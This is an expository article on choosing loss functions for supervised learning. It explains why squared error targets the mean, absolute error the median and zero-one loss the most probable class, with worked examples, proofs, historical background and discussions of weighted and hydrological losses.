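# Choosing a Loss Function for Supervised Learning: Zero-One, Squared and Absolute Error and What Each Estimates

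## What is a loss function, and what does minimising the average loss do?

Supervised learning is the part of machine learning in which a program uses past cases with known outcomes to learn how to predict. Each case pairs an input with an outcome, such as a photograph with the name of the animal in it, or the size and location of a house with its price. The program uses these pairs to build a prediction rule, a function that takes any input, old or new, and returns a guess at the outcome.

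A loss function makes it possible to compare prediction rules by measuring how bad their mistakes are. It takes a prediction and the actual outcome and returns a number, which is larger for worse mistakes. Most training searches for the rule with the smallest average loss on past cases. The textbook choices are zero-one loss, squared error and absolute error, all of which are zero for a perfect prediction. But when the same input can have different outcomes, no prediction is right every time, and the best one depends on the loss. It is the most probable class for zero-one loss, the mean for squared error and the median for absolute error.

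### Inputs, outcomes and chance

*Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, a guide for Swiss actuaries by Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer (2022), uses data on 82,017 insurance claims by injured workers. The input X holds what the insurer knows early on, such as the worker's age, weekly pay and hours, and a first estimate of the claim's cost. The outcome Y is the claim's final cost. Claims from two workers with identical records can cost very different amounts, and Fissler and colleagues warn against hoping that the input will determine the outcome completely.

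The theory therefore treats the pair (X, Y) as random, with a joint distribution that gives the probability of every combination of input and outcome. This distribution combines how often each input x occurs with the conditional distribution of the outcome at x, meaning how outcomes are distributed among cases that share that input. Nearly everything below concerns the conditional distribution.

As with amounts, the same input may carry different class labels. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, give two reasons for this. The first is labelling error, as when people sorting emails into spam and non-spam sometimes mislabel them. The second is that classes may overlap. For example, a person 1.70 metres tall might be male with probability 0.6, and more careful labelling won't change that. The distinction doesn't matter for prediction, because in both cases the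 label has a conditional probability between 0 and 1 given the input.

The standard theory also assumes that the training examples come independently from one fixed joint distribution, and that future cases come from it too. This strong assumption fails in drug discovery, for instance, where chemists pick the compounds they test instead of sampling them at random.

### Three losses and the risk

Write z for the prediction and y for the outcome. The three losses are

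- zero-one loss: L(z, y) = 0 if z = y, and 1 otherwise;
- squared error: L(z, y) = (z − y)²;
- absolute error: L(z, y) = |z − y|.

An error of 1 gives a loss of 1 under all three loss functions. An error of 10 gives a loss of 100 under squared error, 10 under absolute error and 1 under zero-one loss. Zero-one loss is used mainly for classification, where it counts the misclassifications, as Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) write in *Machine Learning*. It also works for numbers if exact values recur.

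A loss prices one prediction. To price a whole rule f, one takes the expected loss over the joint distribution, which is the risk of the rule:

R(f) = E( L(f(X), Y) ).

Here E stands for the average over all combinations of input and outcome, each weighted by its probability.

### One input at a time

Finding the function with the smallest risk looks like a hard problem, since there are vastly many functions. If the search may range over all of them, though, the problem falls apart into small ones. Fix an input x and let r_x(z) be the expected loss of the prediction z among cases with that input. Rosasco (2025), in *Learning functions, operators and dynamical systems with kernels*, calls this the inner risk. When there are finitely many inputs, the risk of a rule is

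R(f) = Σ P(X = x) · r_x(f(x)),

with the sum running over the inputs; for continuous inputs an integral replaces the sum. The rule enters each term only through its value at that one input. Suppose there are two inputs, A in 90% of cases and B in 10%. Then

R(f) = 0.9 · r_A(f(A)) + 0.1 · r_B(f(B)),

and changing the prediction at B leaves the first term exactly where it was. So the best one can do is to make r_A as small as possible by choosing f(A), make r_B as small as possible by choosing f(B), and glue the two answers together. No other rule can have a smaller risk, because no other rule can have a smaller term anywhere. (With infinitely many inputs, mathematicians have to check that the glued function is well behaved enough to have a risk at all. Rosasco leaves that to the measure-theory books.)

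The best prediction at x therefore depends only on the loss and the conditional distribution at x. It does not depend on how common x is or on what happens at neighbouring inputs. The argument requires that each prediction can be set separately. A straight line does not allow this, because moving it at one input moves it at others. Models too simple to fit the truth need separate treatment.

### Five outcomes at a single input

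Since the problem reduces to one input, a small distribution is enough to show what a loss does. Suppose the outcomes at some input are 0, 0, 1, 4 and 10, all equally likely, so 0 has probability 0.4 and the other values 0.2 each. The mean is 3, the median (the middle value) is 1, and the mode (the most frequent value) is 0. The table gives the total loss over the five outcomes when each of these three values is the prediction.

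| Prediction | Total squared error | Total absolute error | Total zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (mean) | **72** | 16 | 5 |
| 1 (median) | 92 | **14** | 4 |
| 0 (mode) | 117 | 15 | **3** |

A different prediction has the lowest total in each column. Under squared error, the outcome 10 contributes 81 of the 92 points at the prediction 1. Moving the prediction up to 3 cuts that contribution to 49, which more than offsets the extra error on the small outcomes. Under absolute error, the same move brings the prediction 2 closer to two outcomes and takes it 2 further from three, so the total rises from 14 to 16. This change depends on how many outcomes lie on each side, and the distance of the 10 is irrelevant. Under zero-one loss, a near miss counts as a full error, so the mean has the maximum total of 5 because no outcome equals 3.

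The table compares only three candidates, but no other number has a lower average loss than the best candidate for each loss function. The next section gives the general proofs for the mean and the median.

Which column is right depends on what the prediction is for. If an insurer charges 1 for each of five claims like these, it collects 5 and pays out 15, so the mean is the sensible target for pricing, and Fissler and colleagues choose it for that reason. Someone who wants to predict the exact value as often as possible should predict 0.

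### Choosing the loss first

The approach here, choosing a loss and then finding the best rule for it, comes from statistical decision theory. *Decision functions*, a textbook chapter, quotes the economist Edgeworth, who wrote in 1887 that Gauss and Laplace had sought the most advantageous value, "taking into account the frequency and the seriousness of the error incurred", rather than the value most likely to be right. The mathematician Abraham Wald later developed the formal theory. According to the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences' *Abraham Wald* (2008), he was the first to treat estimation and hypothesis testing formally as decisions under uncertainty, in a 1939 paper that introduced both the loss, under the name "weight function", and the risk.

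Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, calls the loss "a datum of the problem", meaning that the statistician is given it with the question and does not derive it from the observations. In one of his examples, a buyer must accept or reject a factory lot with an unknown share of defective units. The loss from accepting grows as that share rises above some tolerable level, and the loss from rejecting grows as it falls below that level. When nobody can put figures on the losses, as when deciding whether to accept a scientific hypothesis, Wald suggests "simple" losses that take only the values 0 and 1, since these require only sorting decisions into correct and wrong. He treats squared error as another special case, which underlay much of the theory of estimation at the time.

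Wald's loss compares a decision with the true distribution, whereas the loss in supervised learning compares a prediction with a single outcome. His risk also includes the cost of gathering the observations. Supervised learning still uses his principle that "best" has no meaning until someone has stated the loss.

### From a loss to its target, and back

The target quantity of a loss is the feature of the conditional distribution that minimises the expected loss. In the five-number example, the target quantities are the mean, the median and the mode. One can also start with a feature one wants to know and look for a loss that matches it. Gneiting (2010) defines two terms for this in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*. A loss is consistent for a target quantity if predicting that quantity gives the smallest expected loss for every distribution in a stated class. It is strictly consistent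 if no other prediction does equally well. The class matters because if the outcome has a finite mean but infinite variance, every prediction has infinite expected squared error, so none is better than another. Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean among distributions with finite variance.

A loss that doesn't match the quantity being forecast can rank a constant guess above an informed forecast. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a very volatile asset price. One forecaster knew how the prices arose and always reported the true conditional mean, while a "pessimist" said 0.05 every day. The informed forecaster had the lower average squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist had the lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. This happened because expected absolute error is minimised by the median, not the mean. A forecaster with the same knowledge who reported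 the median, which in this simulation is less than half the mean, had an average absolute error of 0.86.

Multiplying a loss by a positive constant, or adding a term that depends only on the outcome, does not change the best prediction, as Gneiting notes. These changes scale every prediction's expected loss by the same factor or shift it by the same amount, so the order of the predictions stays the same. Subtracting y² from the squared error in the example changes the totals from 72, 92 and 117 to −45, −25 and 0, and 3 still has the lowest total. Multiplying by a factor that varies with the outcome can change the best prediction. If the factor is the outcome itself, so that the loss is y(z − y)², the best prediction is the mean of Y² divided by the mean of Y, which for the five numbers is 117/15 = 7.8 rather than 3.

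A target quantity is elicitable if at least one loss is strictly consistent for it. Gneiting traces the idea to Osband in 1985 and the word to Lambert, Pennock and Shoham in 2008. The mean and the median are elicitable, but the variance is not. To see why, suppose some loss were strictly consistent for the variance. An outcome that is always 0 has variance 0, and so does an outcome that is always 10, so predicting 0 would minimise the expected loss in both cases. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the outcome is 0 or 10. The expected loss of any prediction is the average of its losses in the two cases, so 0 is still the best prediction. But the variance is now 25, which contradicts the assumption that the loss is strictly consistent for the variance. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (Navas, 2026) gives the general form of this test,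 which is that if two distributions share a value of an elicitable quantity, every mixture of them must share it as well.

### Bayes risk and excess risk

The Bayes risk is the risk that remains even with the best possible rule, chosen with full knowledge of the distribution. If the five-number input were the only input, the Bayes risk would be 72/5 = 14.4 for squared error, 14/5 = 2.8 for absolute error and 3/5 = 0.6 for zero-one loss. In von Luxburg and Schölkopf's example, the best possible rule has a 40% error rate at a height of 1.70 metres.

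The excess risk of a rule is its risk minus the Bayes risk, so it measures the part of the loss that a better rule could remove. In the example, predicting 1 has a squared-error risk of 18.4 and an excess risk of 4. The excess risk is usually more informative than the risk, because a high risk may only mean that the outcome is hard to predict. Also, adding a term to the loss that depends only on the outcome changes the risk and the Bayes risk equally, so the excess risk stays the same.

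### From the distribution to a sample

All of this supposes a known distribution, and in practice nobody has one. What people have is n training examples, and so they replace the expectation with an average over those examples, the empirical risk:

R_emp(f) = (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Empirical risk minimisation means choosing, from a given set of rules, the one with the smallest empirical risk. It can be expected to work because of the law of large numbers. For any rule f fixed in advance, the losses on independent examples are independent draws with mean R(f), so their average approaches R(f) as the number of examples n grows. For losses between 0 and 1, the Chernoff-Hoeffding inequality bounds the probability that the average differs from R(f) by ε or more by 2·exp(−2nε²). With 1,000 examples, the chance that a fixed rule's empirical risk is off by 0.05 or more is below 1.4%.

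Training picks the rule after looking at the examples, so the rule is not fixed in advance, and its empirical risk can be far below its risk on new cases. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give an example where inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label is −1 below one half and +1 from there up. Their rule stores the training examples, repeats the stored label for any input among them, and answers +1 for every other input. It minimises the empirical risk, which is zero, but it is wrong on half of new cases, even though the Bayes risk is also zero.

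The input-by-input argument allowed every possible rule, which is harmless when the distribution is known. With only a sample, this fails because the allowed rules include ones that merely memorise the examples. The set of rules must therefore be limited so that the empirical risk is close to the true risk for all of them at once. For a set of m rules, the bound on the probability of a large gap between the two risks grows by a factor of m. With 1,000 rules and 1,000 examples, the bound for a gap of 0.05 exceeds 1 and is uninformative, but with 5,000 examples it is below one in ten million. If no gap in the set exceeds ε, the rule that training picks has a true risk at most 2ε above that of the best rule in the set, because the chosen rule's true risk may be up to ε above its empirical risk and the best rule's empirical risk may be up to ε above its true risk.

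Under these conditions, the choice of loss has the same effect on the data as on the distribution. If 0, 0, 1, 4 and 10 are five training outcomes at one input, the predictions that minimise the empirical risk under squared, absolute and zero-one error are the sample mean, median and mode, respectively. Navas explains that the empirical risk converges to the expected loss as the sample grows. If the loss is strictly consistent, only the target quantity minimises the expected loss, and under the usual regularity conditions the trained prediction converges to that quantity.

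## Why does squared error estimate the mean and absolute error the median?

If a rule may predict any value at each input, it is enough to prove both results at a single fixed input. Let Y be the outcome among cases that share that input, and let μ be the mean of Y. The means, medians and probabilities in the proofs all refer to the conditional distribution of Y given that input.

### Squared error

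Assume for now that Y has a finite variance. The error of a prediction z has two parts, the gap between the prediction and the mean and the gap between the mean and the outcome:

z − Y = (z − μ) + (μ − Y).

Squaring both sides gives

(z − Y)² = (z − μ)² + 2(z − μ)(μ − Y) + (μ − Y)².

Now take the expectation of each term. The first is a constant, since neither z nor μ depends on how the outcome turns out. In the middle term, 2(z − μ) is a constant and μ − Y averages to zero, because deviations above and below the mean cancel. The last term averages to the variance. Hence

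E (z − Y)² = Var(Y) + (z − μ)².

The variance does not depend on the prediction z. The other term is zero at z = μ and positive everywhere else, so the mean is the unique best prediction.

The five outcomes 0, 0, 1, 4 and 10 have mean 3 and variance 14.4, so the formula gives the prediction 0 an expected loss of 14.4 + 3² = 23.4. This is one fifth of the total of 117 found earlier.

Calculus gives the same result. SLDS LMU's *Introduction to Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides, differentiates the sum of squares Σ(yᵢ − z)² to get −2Σ(yᵢ − z), which is zero only when the deviations add up to zero. At the mean, 3, the deviations are −3, −3, −2, 1 and 7. Each outcome contributes to the derivative in proportion to its distance from the prediction, and these contributions cancel at the mean.

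The expansion also puts a value on the two kinds of risk. At one input the Bayes risk is the variance and the excess risk is the squared distance from the mean. Writing m(x) for the conditional mean at x and averaging over inputs gives

R(f) = E Var(Y | X) + E (f(X) − m(X))².

Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules*, use this split to separate noise in the outcome from ignorance of the true distribution. They train several models, each predicting a mean and a variance. The average predicted variance estimates the noise. To estimate the ignorance, they treat each model in turn as the truth and average the squared distances between the predicted means, which equals twice the variance of those means. If the models agree closely and the predicted variance is large, a better model would not help much.

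### Absolute error

The absolute error |z − Y| has a kink at z = Y and no equally neat expansion. Instead, we can move the prediction slightly and count the outcomes it gets closer to. Suppose the prediction moves from z to z + h, where h is small and positive.

- If the outcome is at or below z, the error grows by h.
- If the outcome is at or above z + h, the error shrinks by h.
- If the outcome lies strictly between, the error changes by less than h, and the probability of this case vanishes as h goes to zero.

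Per unit of movement, the expected loss therefore changes by

P(Y ≤ z) − P(Y > z).

Raising the prediction z slightly reduces the expected absolute error if less than half the probability lies at or below z, and lowering it slightly reduces the error if less than half lies at or above z. When neither change helps, at least half the probability lies at or below z and at least half lies at or above it, so z is a median. No prediction further away has a lower expected error, because |z − y| is a convex function of z for every outcome y, an average of convex functions is convex, and any local minimum of a convex function is a global minimum.

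In the five-number example, 40% of the probability lies at or below any prediction between 0 and 1, and 60% lies above. The slope there is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the average loss falls from 3.0 at the prediction 0 to 2.8 at 1. Between 1 and 4, 60% lies at or below the prediction and 40% above, so the slope is +0.2 and the average loss rises to 3.2 at the prediction 3. Replacing the outcome 10 with 1,000 would not change these slopes. The median would stay at 1, while the mean would jump from 3 to 201, which is why absolute error is known for resisting outliers.

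Sometimes the slope is zero over a whole interval. If we drop one of the zeros, leaving 0, 1, 4 and 10, any prediction between 1 and 4 has two outcomes on each side. A small change in the prediction then reduces the error for two outcomes by exactly as much as it increases the error for the other two. The total absolute error is 13 for every prediction from 1 to 4, and every number in that interval is a median. Most software reports the midpoint, 2.5, by convention, but its absolute error is the same as that of 1.2. For a continuous outcome, this happens only if an interval with zero probability has exactly half the distribution on each side. Gneiting's definition of strict consistency allows for this by letting the target quantity be a set of values and requiring only that any prediction outside the set have a higher expected loss than those inside.

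### How the two targets differ

For a symmetric distribution, the mean (if it exists) equals the median, so both losses have the same target. Gneiting cites a more general 1969 result by Clive Granger. If the density is symmetric and continuous with a single peak, any loss that depends only on the size of the error and is smallest at zero error is consistent for the common centre. The differences below matter for skewed outcomes such as prices, claims and river flows.

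The squared-error proof assumed a finite variance, but a finite mean is enough if y² is first subtracted from the loss, which changes no comparison between predictions. This leaves z² − 2zy, whose expectation z² − 2zμ is smallest at z = μ even if the variance is infinite. If the mean is infinite too, there is no finite mean for squared error to estimate. For example, suppose an outcome is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number t with probability 1/t. Its mean is infinite, and averages of ever larger samples keep drifting upward, but its median is 2. Absolute error estimates the median without needing a finite mean, because subtracting |y| from the loss leaves |z − y| − |y|, which always lies between −|z| and |z| and so has a finite expectation.

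The mean and the median also behave differently when the scale changes. House prices vary so widely that modellers often train on the logarithm of the price and convert the predictions back. Suppose houses with a given set of features sell for 100,000, 200,000 or 1,350,000, each with probability one third.

| | Price | Logarithm (base 10) | Converted back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 200,000 | 5.301 | 200,000 |
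| Mean | 550,000 | 5.477 | 300,000 |

Absolute error gives 200,000 whether the model trains on prices or on their logarithms. Squared error gives 550,000 when the model trains on prices, but 300,000, the geometric mean, when it trains on logarithms. The second figure is 45% too low for anyone who wanted the mean price. The gap can be much bigger. If the logarithms (to base e) follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 4, the mean outcome is e³, about 20.1, but converting the mean logarithm back gives only e, about 2.7.

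If an increasing function is applied to the outcomes, the median of the transformed outcomes is the transformed median, because the function keeps the outcomes in the same order. If half of them lie below m, then half of the transformed outcomes lie below the transformed m. The same is true of the mean for every distribution only if the transformation is linear, of the form a + bY. When two outcomes are equally likely, their mean is their midpoint, so the transformation would have to send the midpoint of every pair to the midpoint of the transformed values. Only straight lines do that. For example, if prices are converted from euros to dollars at a fixed rate, the mean dollar price is the converted mean euro price, but the mean of the log prices is generally not the log of the mean price.

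An advantage of the mean is that the mean of a total equals the sum of the individual means, which isn't generally true of medians. Someone who sums predictions to get a budget therefore needs the mean. Suppose each of two independent insurance claims costs 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4. Each claim has a median of 0 and a mean of 4. The total is 0 with probability 0.36, 10 with probability 0.48 and 20 with probability 0.16, so its median is 10 and its mean is 8.

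The contrast is starkest when the outcome can only be 0 or 1. Let it be 1 with probability 0.3. The expected squared error of a prediction z is

0.7z² + 0.3(1 − z)² = 0.21 + (z − 0.3)²,

and the best prediction is 0.3, since the mean of such an outcome is the probability of a 1. For z between 0 and 1 the expected absolute error is

0.7z + 0.3(1 − z) = 0.3 + 0.4z,

and the best prediction is 0. It would also be 0 if the probability were 0.01 or 0.49. Just above one half it jumps to 1, and at exactly one half every number from 0 to 1 does equally well. Squared error on class labels thus recovers a probability, and absolute error recovers only the more probable label.

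### Laplace, Legendre and Gauss

The result about the median is older than the method of least squares. In a memoir of 1774, which Stigler (1986) translated in *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, Laplace asked how to settle on one time for an event when the observations of it disagree. He worked with a probability distribution for the true time and considered two ways of picking a value from it. One was the instant that the true time is equally likely to precede or follow. The other was the instant that makes the expected size of the error as small as possible, which he thought astronomers should prefer. He then proved that they are the same instant. (This is the median of a distribution for the unknown time, and not the median of the observations.)

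Legendre published the method of least squares in 1805, in a work on comet orbits. *The Method of Least Squares*, a survey of later proofs of the method, notes that it was easy to apply but lacked a theoretical foundation. Gauss supplied one in 1809. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Gauss, Carl Friedrich*, he postulated that the arithmetic mean of direct measurements is the value to adopt, and derived the normal distribution as the only symmetric, single-peaked law of error consistent with this. Least squares follows from the normal distribution. But because the argument assumes the mean, it cannot explain why anyone should want it.

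Gauss's second attempt is the one that resembles modern loss functions. In *Theoria combinationis observationum erroribus minimis obnoxiae*, presented in two parts in 1821 and 1823, he treated an error as a loss that grows with the square of the error. *The Method of Least Squares* reports that critics accused him of begging the question. Gauss had anticipated this objection and granted that the choice was arbitrary. He argued that the question is inherently too vague to settle without some convention, and he chose the square for its simplicity. He added that Laplace's absolute error was no less arbitrary. It was also much harder to compute with, and in practice Laplace could minimise expected absolute error only for normally distributed errors, where the mean and the median are the same.

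### Other losses for the mean

The square is not even the only loss that leads to the mean. John Maynard Keynes came across the full family in 1911, when he asked which laws of error make the arithmetic mean the most probable value, and Leonard Savage characterised it as a family of losses in 1971. In Gneiting's statement, Savage's theorem covers losses that are never negative, are zero for a perfect prediction, and vary smoothly with the prediction. Such a loss is consistent for the mean if and only if it has the form

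L(z, y) = φ(y) − φ(z) − φ′(z)(y − z)

for some convex function φ with slope φ′. These are the Bregman losses. To picture one, draw the curve φ and its tangent at the prediction z. The loss is the height of the curve above that tangent at the outcome y. It can't be negative, because a convex curve never dips below its tangents. With φ(y) = y² the formula reduces to (y − z)².

It takes two lines to check that every such loss leads to the mean. Since Y enters the last term only through Y − z, whose expectation is μ − z,

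E L(z, Y) = E φ(Y) − φ(z) − φ′(z)(μ − z).

At z = μ the last term vanishes and this equals E φ(Y) − φ(μ). Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves φ(μ) − φ(z) − φ′(z)(μ − z), which is L(z, μ). So

E L(z, Y) = E L(μ, Y) + L(z, μ),

and "variance plus squared distance" turns out to be the special case for the square. If φ is strictly convex, L(z, μ) is positive unless z = μ, and the loss is strictly consistent.

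The harder half of the theorem is that nothing else works. Let the outcome be a with probability p and b otherwise, and let L′(z, y) be the slope of the loss as the prediction moves. If the mean is the best prediction, the expected slope must be zero there:

p L′(z, a) + (1 − p) L′(z, b) = 0 at z = pa + (1 − p)b.

At that same point, p(z − a) + (1 − p)(z − b) = 0. Both equations can hold only if L′(z, a)/(z − a) equals L′(z, b)/(z − b). Since a and b were arbitrary values on either side of z, the ratio cannot depend on the outcome at all, and

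L′(z, y) = h(z)(z − y)

for some function h that is never negative. Integrating this gives the Bregman formula, with h as the second derivative of φ. Gneiting names the method Osband's principle, after an unpublished thesis of 1985. It says how much freedom a designer has: the factor h(z) can make errors dearer at some prediction levels than at others, but at any given prediction each outcome must still pull in proportion to its distance.

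An example that looks nothing like a square is QLIKE, a loss for positive quantities with φ(y) = −log y:

L(z, y) = y/z − log(y/z) − 1.

QLIKE loss depends only on the ratio of outcome to prediction, so switching currency leaves every loss unchanged. If the outcome is 100, predicting 50 has a loss of 0.31 and predicting 200 a loss of 0.19. Under squared error, the order is reversed, with losses of 2,500 and 10,000. Yet the expected QLIKE loss is μ/z + log z plus a constant, and setting its derivative to zero gives z = μ, the same best prediction as under squared error.

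QLIKE is regularly used to evaluate forecasts of financial volatility. Gneiting cites Patton and Sheppard, who recommend it and found that it makes real differences between forecasters easier to detect. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, apply it to daily variance forecasts for a future on the S&P stock index between 2008 and 2022. A model that uses data from trading within the day had an average loss of 1.775, compared with 2.522 for a standard model without that data. Apart from a constant factor, squared error is the only Bregman loss that is symmetric in prediction and outcome.

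### Other losses for the median

For the median, Gneiting credits the matching theorem to Thomson in 1979 and Saerens in 2000. Under the same kind of smoothness conditions, and again up to a constant factor, the consistent losses are those of the form

L(z, y) = |g(z) − g(y)|

where g never decreases. A strictly increasing g makes the loss strictly consistent, provided that g(Y) has a finite expectation. (Different weights for predicting too high and too low would give other quantiles.)

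Minimising the expected distance between g(z) and g(Y) makes g(z) a median of g(Y). Since g preserves order, z is then a median of Y, as in the house price example. With g(y) = log y, the loss is |log z − log y|, the absolute error on the logarithms, which estimates the median price. Squared error on the logarithms, (log z − log y)², is not a Bregman loss, and it estimates the geometric mean.

If g is bounded, the loss is bounded too, so the expected loss is finite for every distribution, however heavy its tails. For the mean, choosing φ(y) = y²/(1 + |y|), which is close to y² near zero and almost linear far from it, gives a finite expected loss whenever the mean is finite. The resulting loss is strictly consistent for the mean among all such distributions, including those whose expected squared error is infinite.

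### Variants that move the target

Practitioners often adjust a standard loss so that errors on large and small outcomes become comparable, and many such adjustments change what the loss estimates. Gneiting proves a general rule for the case where a weight w(y) multiplies the loss. The target becomes the same feature of a different distribution, in which each outcome's probability is proportional to its old probability times w(y). The reason is visible in the sum for the expected loss,

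Σ P(Y = y) · w(y) · L(z, y).

It is the same whether w(y) belongs to the loss or to the probability. This explains the best prediction of 7.8 found earlier for the loss y(z − y)², where the two zeros drop out and the 10 counts ten times as much as the 1.

A weight that depends only on the input doesn't change what the loss estimates, because it is the same for every outcome at that input. An insurer using squared error can give big policies more weight in training and still estimate the mean claim for each policy, but giving big claims more weight would shift the estimate away from the mean.

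Absolute percentage error, |z − y|/y, is the most common case of weighting by the outcome. Its weight is 1/y, so small outcomes count more and the target lies at or below the median. For a positive outcome, a positive prediction that is too low is off by less than 100%, whereas one that is too high can be off by any percentage. Dividing by the prediction instead of the outcome has the opposite effect, because |z − y|/z equals y · |1/z − 1/y|, a median loss with weight y. The table lists the best predictions when the outcomes 1, 4 and 10 are equally likely.

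| Loss | Best prediction | Feature it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 5 | mean |
| QLIKE | 5 | mean |
| Squared error on logarithms | 3.4 | geometric mean |
| Squared error × outcome | 7.8 | mean with weights y |
| Squared error ÷ prediction² | 7.8 | mean with weights y |
| Squared error ÷ outcome² | 1.3 | mean with weights 1/y² |
| Absolute error | 4 | median |
| Absolute error on logarithms | 4 | median |
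| Absolute error ÷ outcome | 1 | median with weights 1/y |
| Absolute error ÷ prediction | 10 | median with weights y |

Three respectable-looking versions of absolute error pick the smallest, the middle and the largest outcome.

Percentage errors give extreme results in Gneiting's simulation of a volatile asset price, where prices are often close to zero. The informed forecaster's average absolute percentage error, expressed as a multiple of the outcome, was 258,000, compared with 14,000 for the pessimist, who always forecast 0.05. A forecaster who said 0.0000000001 every day would have scored 1.00, better than both. There is no best forecast in this case, because any positive number scores worse than a smaller one.

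The loss is still popular. In three surveys of business forecasters between 1995 and 2007, which Gneiting collects, 44% to 52% of respondents used it, while 6% to 10% used squared error. Using several losses together doesn't solve the problem if their targets differ. The US Census Bureau planned to judge its population estimates against the 2010 census by five measures, including root mean squared error and mean absolute percentage error. Gneiting calls this an impossible task for the estimators, because no single procedure can aim at both targets.

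### The Nash–Sutcliffe loss

Hydrologists have used a similar ratio since 1970 to judge predictions of river flow. For one river, the Nash–Sutcliffe loss is the sum of squared errors over a series of days, divided by the sum of squared deviations of the observed flows from their own average:

L(z, y) = Σ (zᵢ − yᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)².

The loss is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for a prediction that repeats the observed average ȳ every day. (Hydrologists usually report 1 minus the loss, called the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency.) For one river whose flows are already on record, the denominator is fixed, so the loss ranks predictions exactly as squared error does. Problems arise when we average the loss over many rivers, which seems natural because the loss has no units.

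Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026), in *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss*, worked out what the averaged loss estimates. They treat the whole series as one outcome with many components. The denominator depends on that outcome, so it acts as a weight, and Gneiting's rule applies. The loss therefore estimates a mean in which each possible series is weighted in inverse proportion to its spread. Suppose a two-day series is equally likely to be (1, 3) or (5, 15). The ordinary mean is (3, 9). The squared deviations from each series' own mean add up to 2 for the first and 50 for the second, so the first counts 25 times as much, and the best prediction under the Nash–Sutcliffe loss is about (1.2, 3.5).

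The same thing happens with real rivers. Tyralis and Papacharalampous took the daily flows of ten French rivers from 1999 to 2018 and computed two shared figures for each day, a plain average over the rivers and an average with the Nash–Sutcliffe weights. One river with an unusually steady flow received 54% of the weight. Rivers with little variation also tended to carry little water, so the weighted average was lower than the plain one on 98.17% of days, with a mean of 0.81 millimetres a day against 1.28. The weighted average had a lower Nash–Sutcliffe loss than the plain average (0.64 against 1.09), but its squared error was about 43% higher.

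The two targets agree when the distribution is symmetric about the same constant level on every day. They also agree for a long series whose spread settles to one fixed value whatever happens, because the weights become nearly equal, provided the remaining differences in weight aren't linked to the flows. In simulations with 100 time steps and normally distributed values, the plain and weighted means had the same Nash–Sutcliffe loss to two decimals. With skewed, log-normal values whose means varied over time, the weighted mean had a loss of 0.96 and the plain mean 1.23, which is worse than repeating each series' own average. The targets still differed for the French series, which were more than 7,000 days long, because the rivers differ in spread regardless of the number of days.

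The choice of loss mattered less when Tyralis and Papacharalampous trained a simple day-ahead forecasting model on the ten rivers, with the same coefficients for every river. On the ten years held back for testing, training with the Nash–Sutcliffe loss instead of squared error reduced the Nash–Sutcliffe loss by 7.9% and raised the squared error by 0.09%. For averages over many series, they recommend training and evaluating with squared error when the task is to predict the mean, and with the Nash–Sutcliffe loss when the task is to predict the weighted mean.

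## What does zero-one loss estimate, and how is a classifier trained for it?

Zero-one loss counts how often the predicted class is wrong, so the best prediction at each input is the most probable class. Training a rule to make that prediction is harder than estimating a mean or a median, because a small change to the rule usually leaves the loss unchanged and so gives the training algorithm little indication of how to improve it. Most classifiers minimise some other loss instead, and researchers study when that still leads to the most probable class.

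### The Bayes classifier

Label two classes +1 and −1, and let η(x) be the probability of +1 among cases with input x. Predicting +1 is wrong with probability 1 − η(x), and predicting −1 is wrong with probability η(x). So the best prediction is +1 when η(x) is at least one half and −1 when it is below. (At exactly one half the two do equally well, and choosing +1 is a convention.) The rule that does this at every input is the Bayes classifier. Its risk is the average of the smaller probability:

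R* = E min(η(X), 1 − η(X)).

With more than two classes, predicting class k is wrong with probability 1 − P(Y = k | X = x). The best prediction is the class with the largest probability, and the Bayes risk becomes

R* = E (1 − max_k P(Y = k | X)).

The most probable class can have a probability below 0.5. If a photograph shows a wolf with probability 0.4, a husky with probability 0.35 and a coyote with probability 0.25, the Bayes classifier predicts a wolf and is wrong with probability 0.6.

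For two classes, the excess risk of any other rule f has a simple form. At an input where η is 0.8, the wrong choice errs in 80% of cases instead of 20%, a difference of 0.6, which is 2η − 1. In general the difference is |2η − 1|, so

R(f) − R* = E ( |2η(X) − 1|, counted only where f disagrees with the Bayes classifier ).

The Bayes classifier predicts +1 whether η is 0.51 or 0.99, although it errs in 49% of cases at the first value and 1% at the second. Under zero-one loss, the best prediction depends only on which side of one half η lies. This makes the task easier in one respect, since a learner that estimates η as 0.6 when it is really 0.99 still predicts the best class. But the predicted class alone is not enough for someone who later decides that one kind of error is worse than the other.

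As von Luxburg and Schölkopf point out, η is unknown in practice, so a learner can only look for a rule whose risk is close to R*.

### Zero-one loss for continuous outcomes

For a continuous outcome, such as an exact waiting time, every value has probability zero. All predictions then have an expected zero-one loss of 1, so the loss cannot rank them. In a training sample whose n outcomes are all different, predicting any one of them gives an average loss of (n − 1)/n, so they all tie for best.

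The usual repair is to count a near miss as a hit. For a chosen half-width ε, the window loss is

L(z, y) = 0 if |z − y| ≤ ε, and 1 otherwise.

The expected loss is one minus the probability that the outcome falls within ε of the prediction. The best prediction is therefore the midpoint of the modal interval, the interval of length 2ε that contains the most probability. For the five outcomes 0, 0, 1, 4 and 10 used earlier, ε = 0.5 gives the prediction 0.5, because the interval from 0 to 1 contains three of them. With ε = 2, the prediction is 2, because the interval from 0 to 4 contains four.

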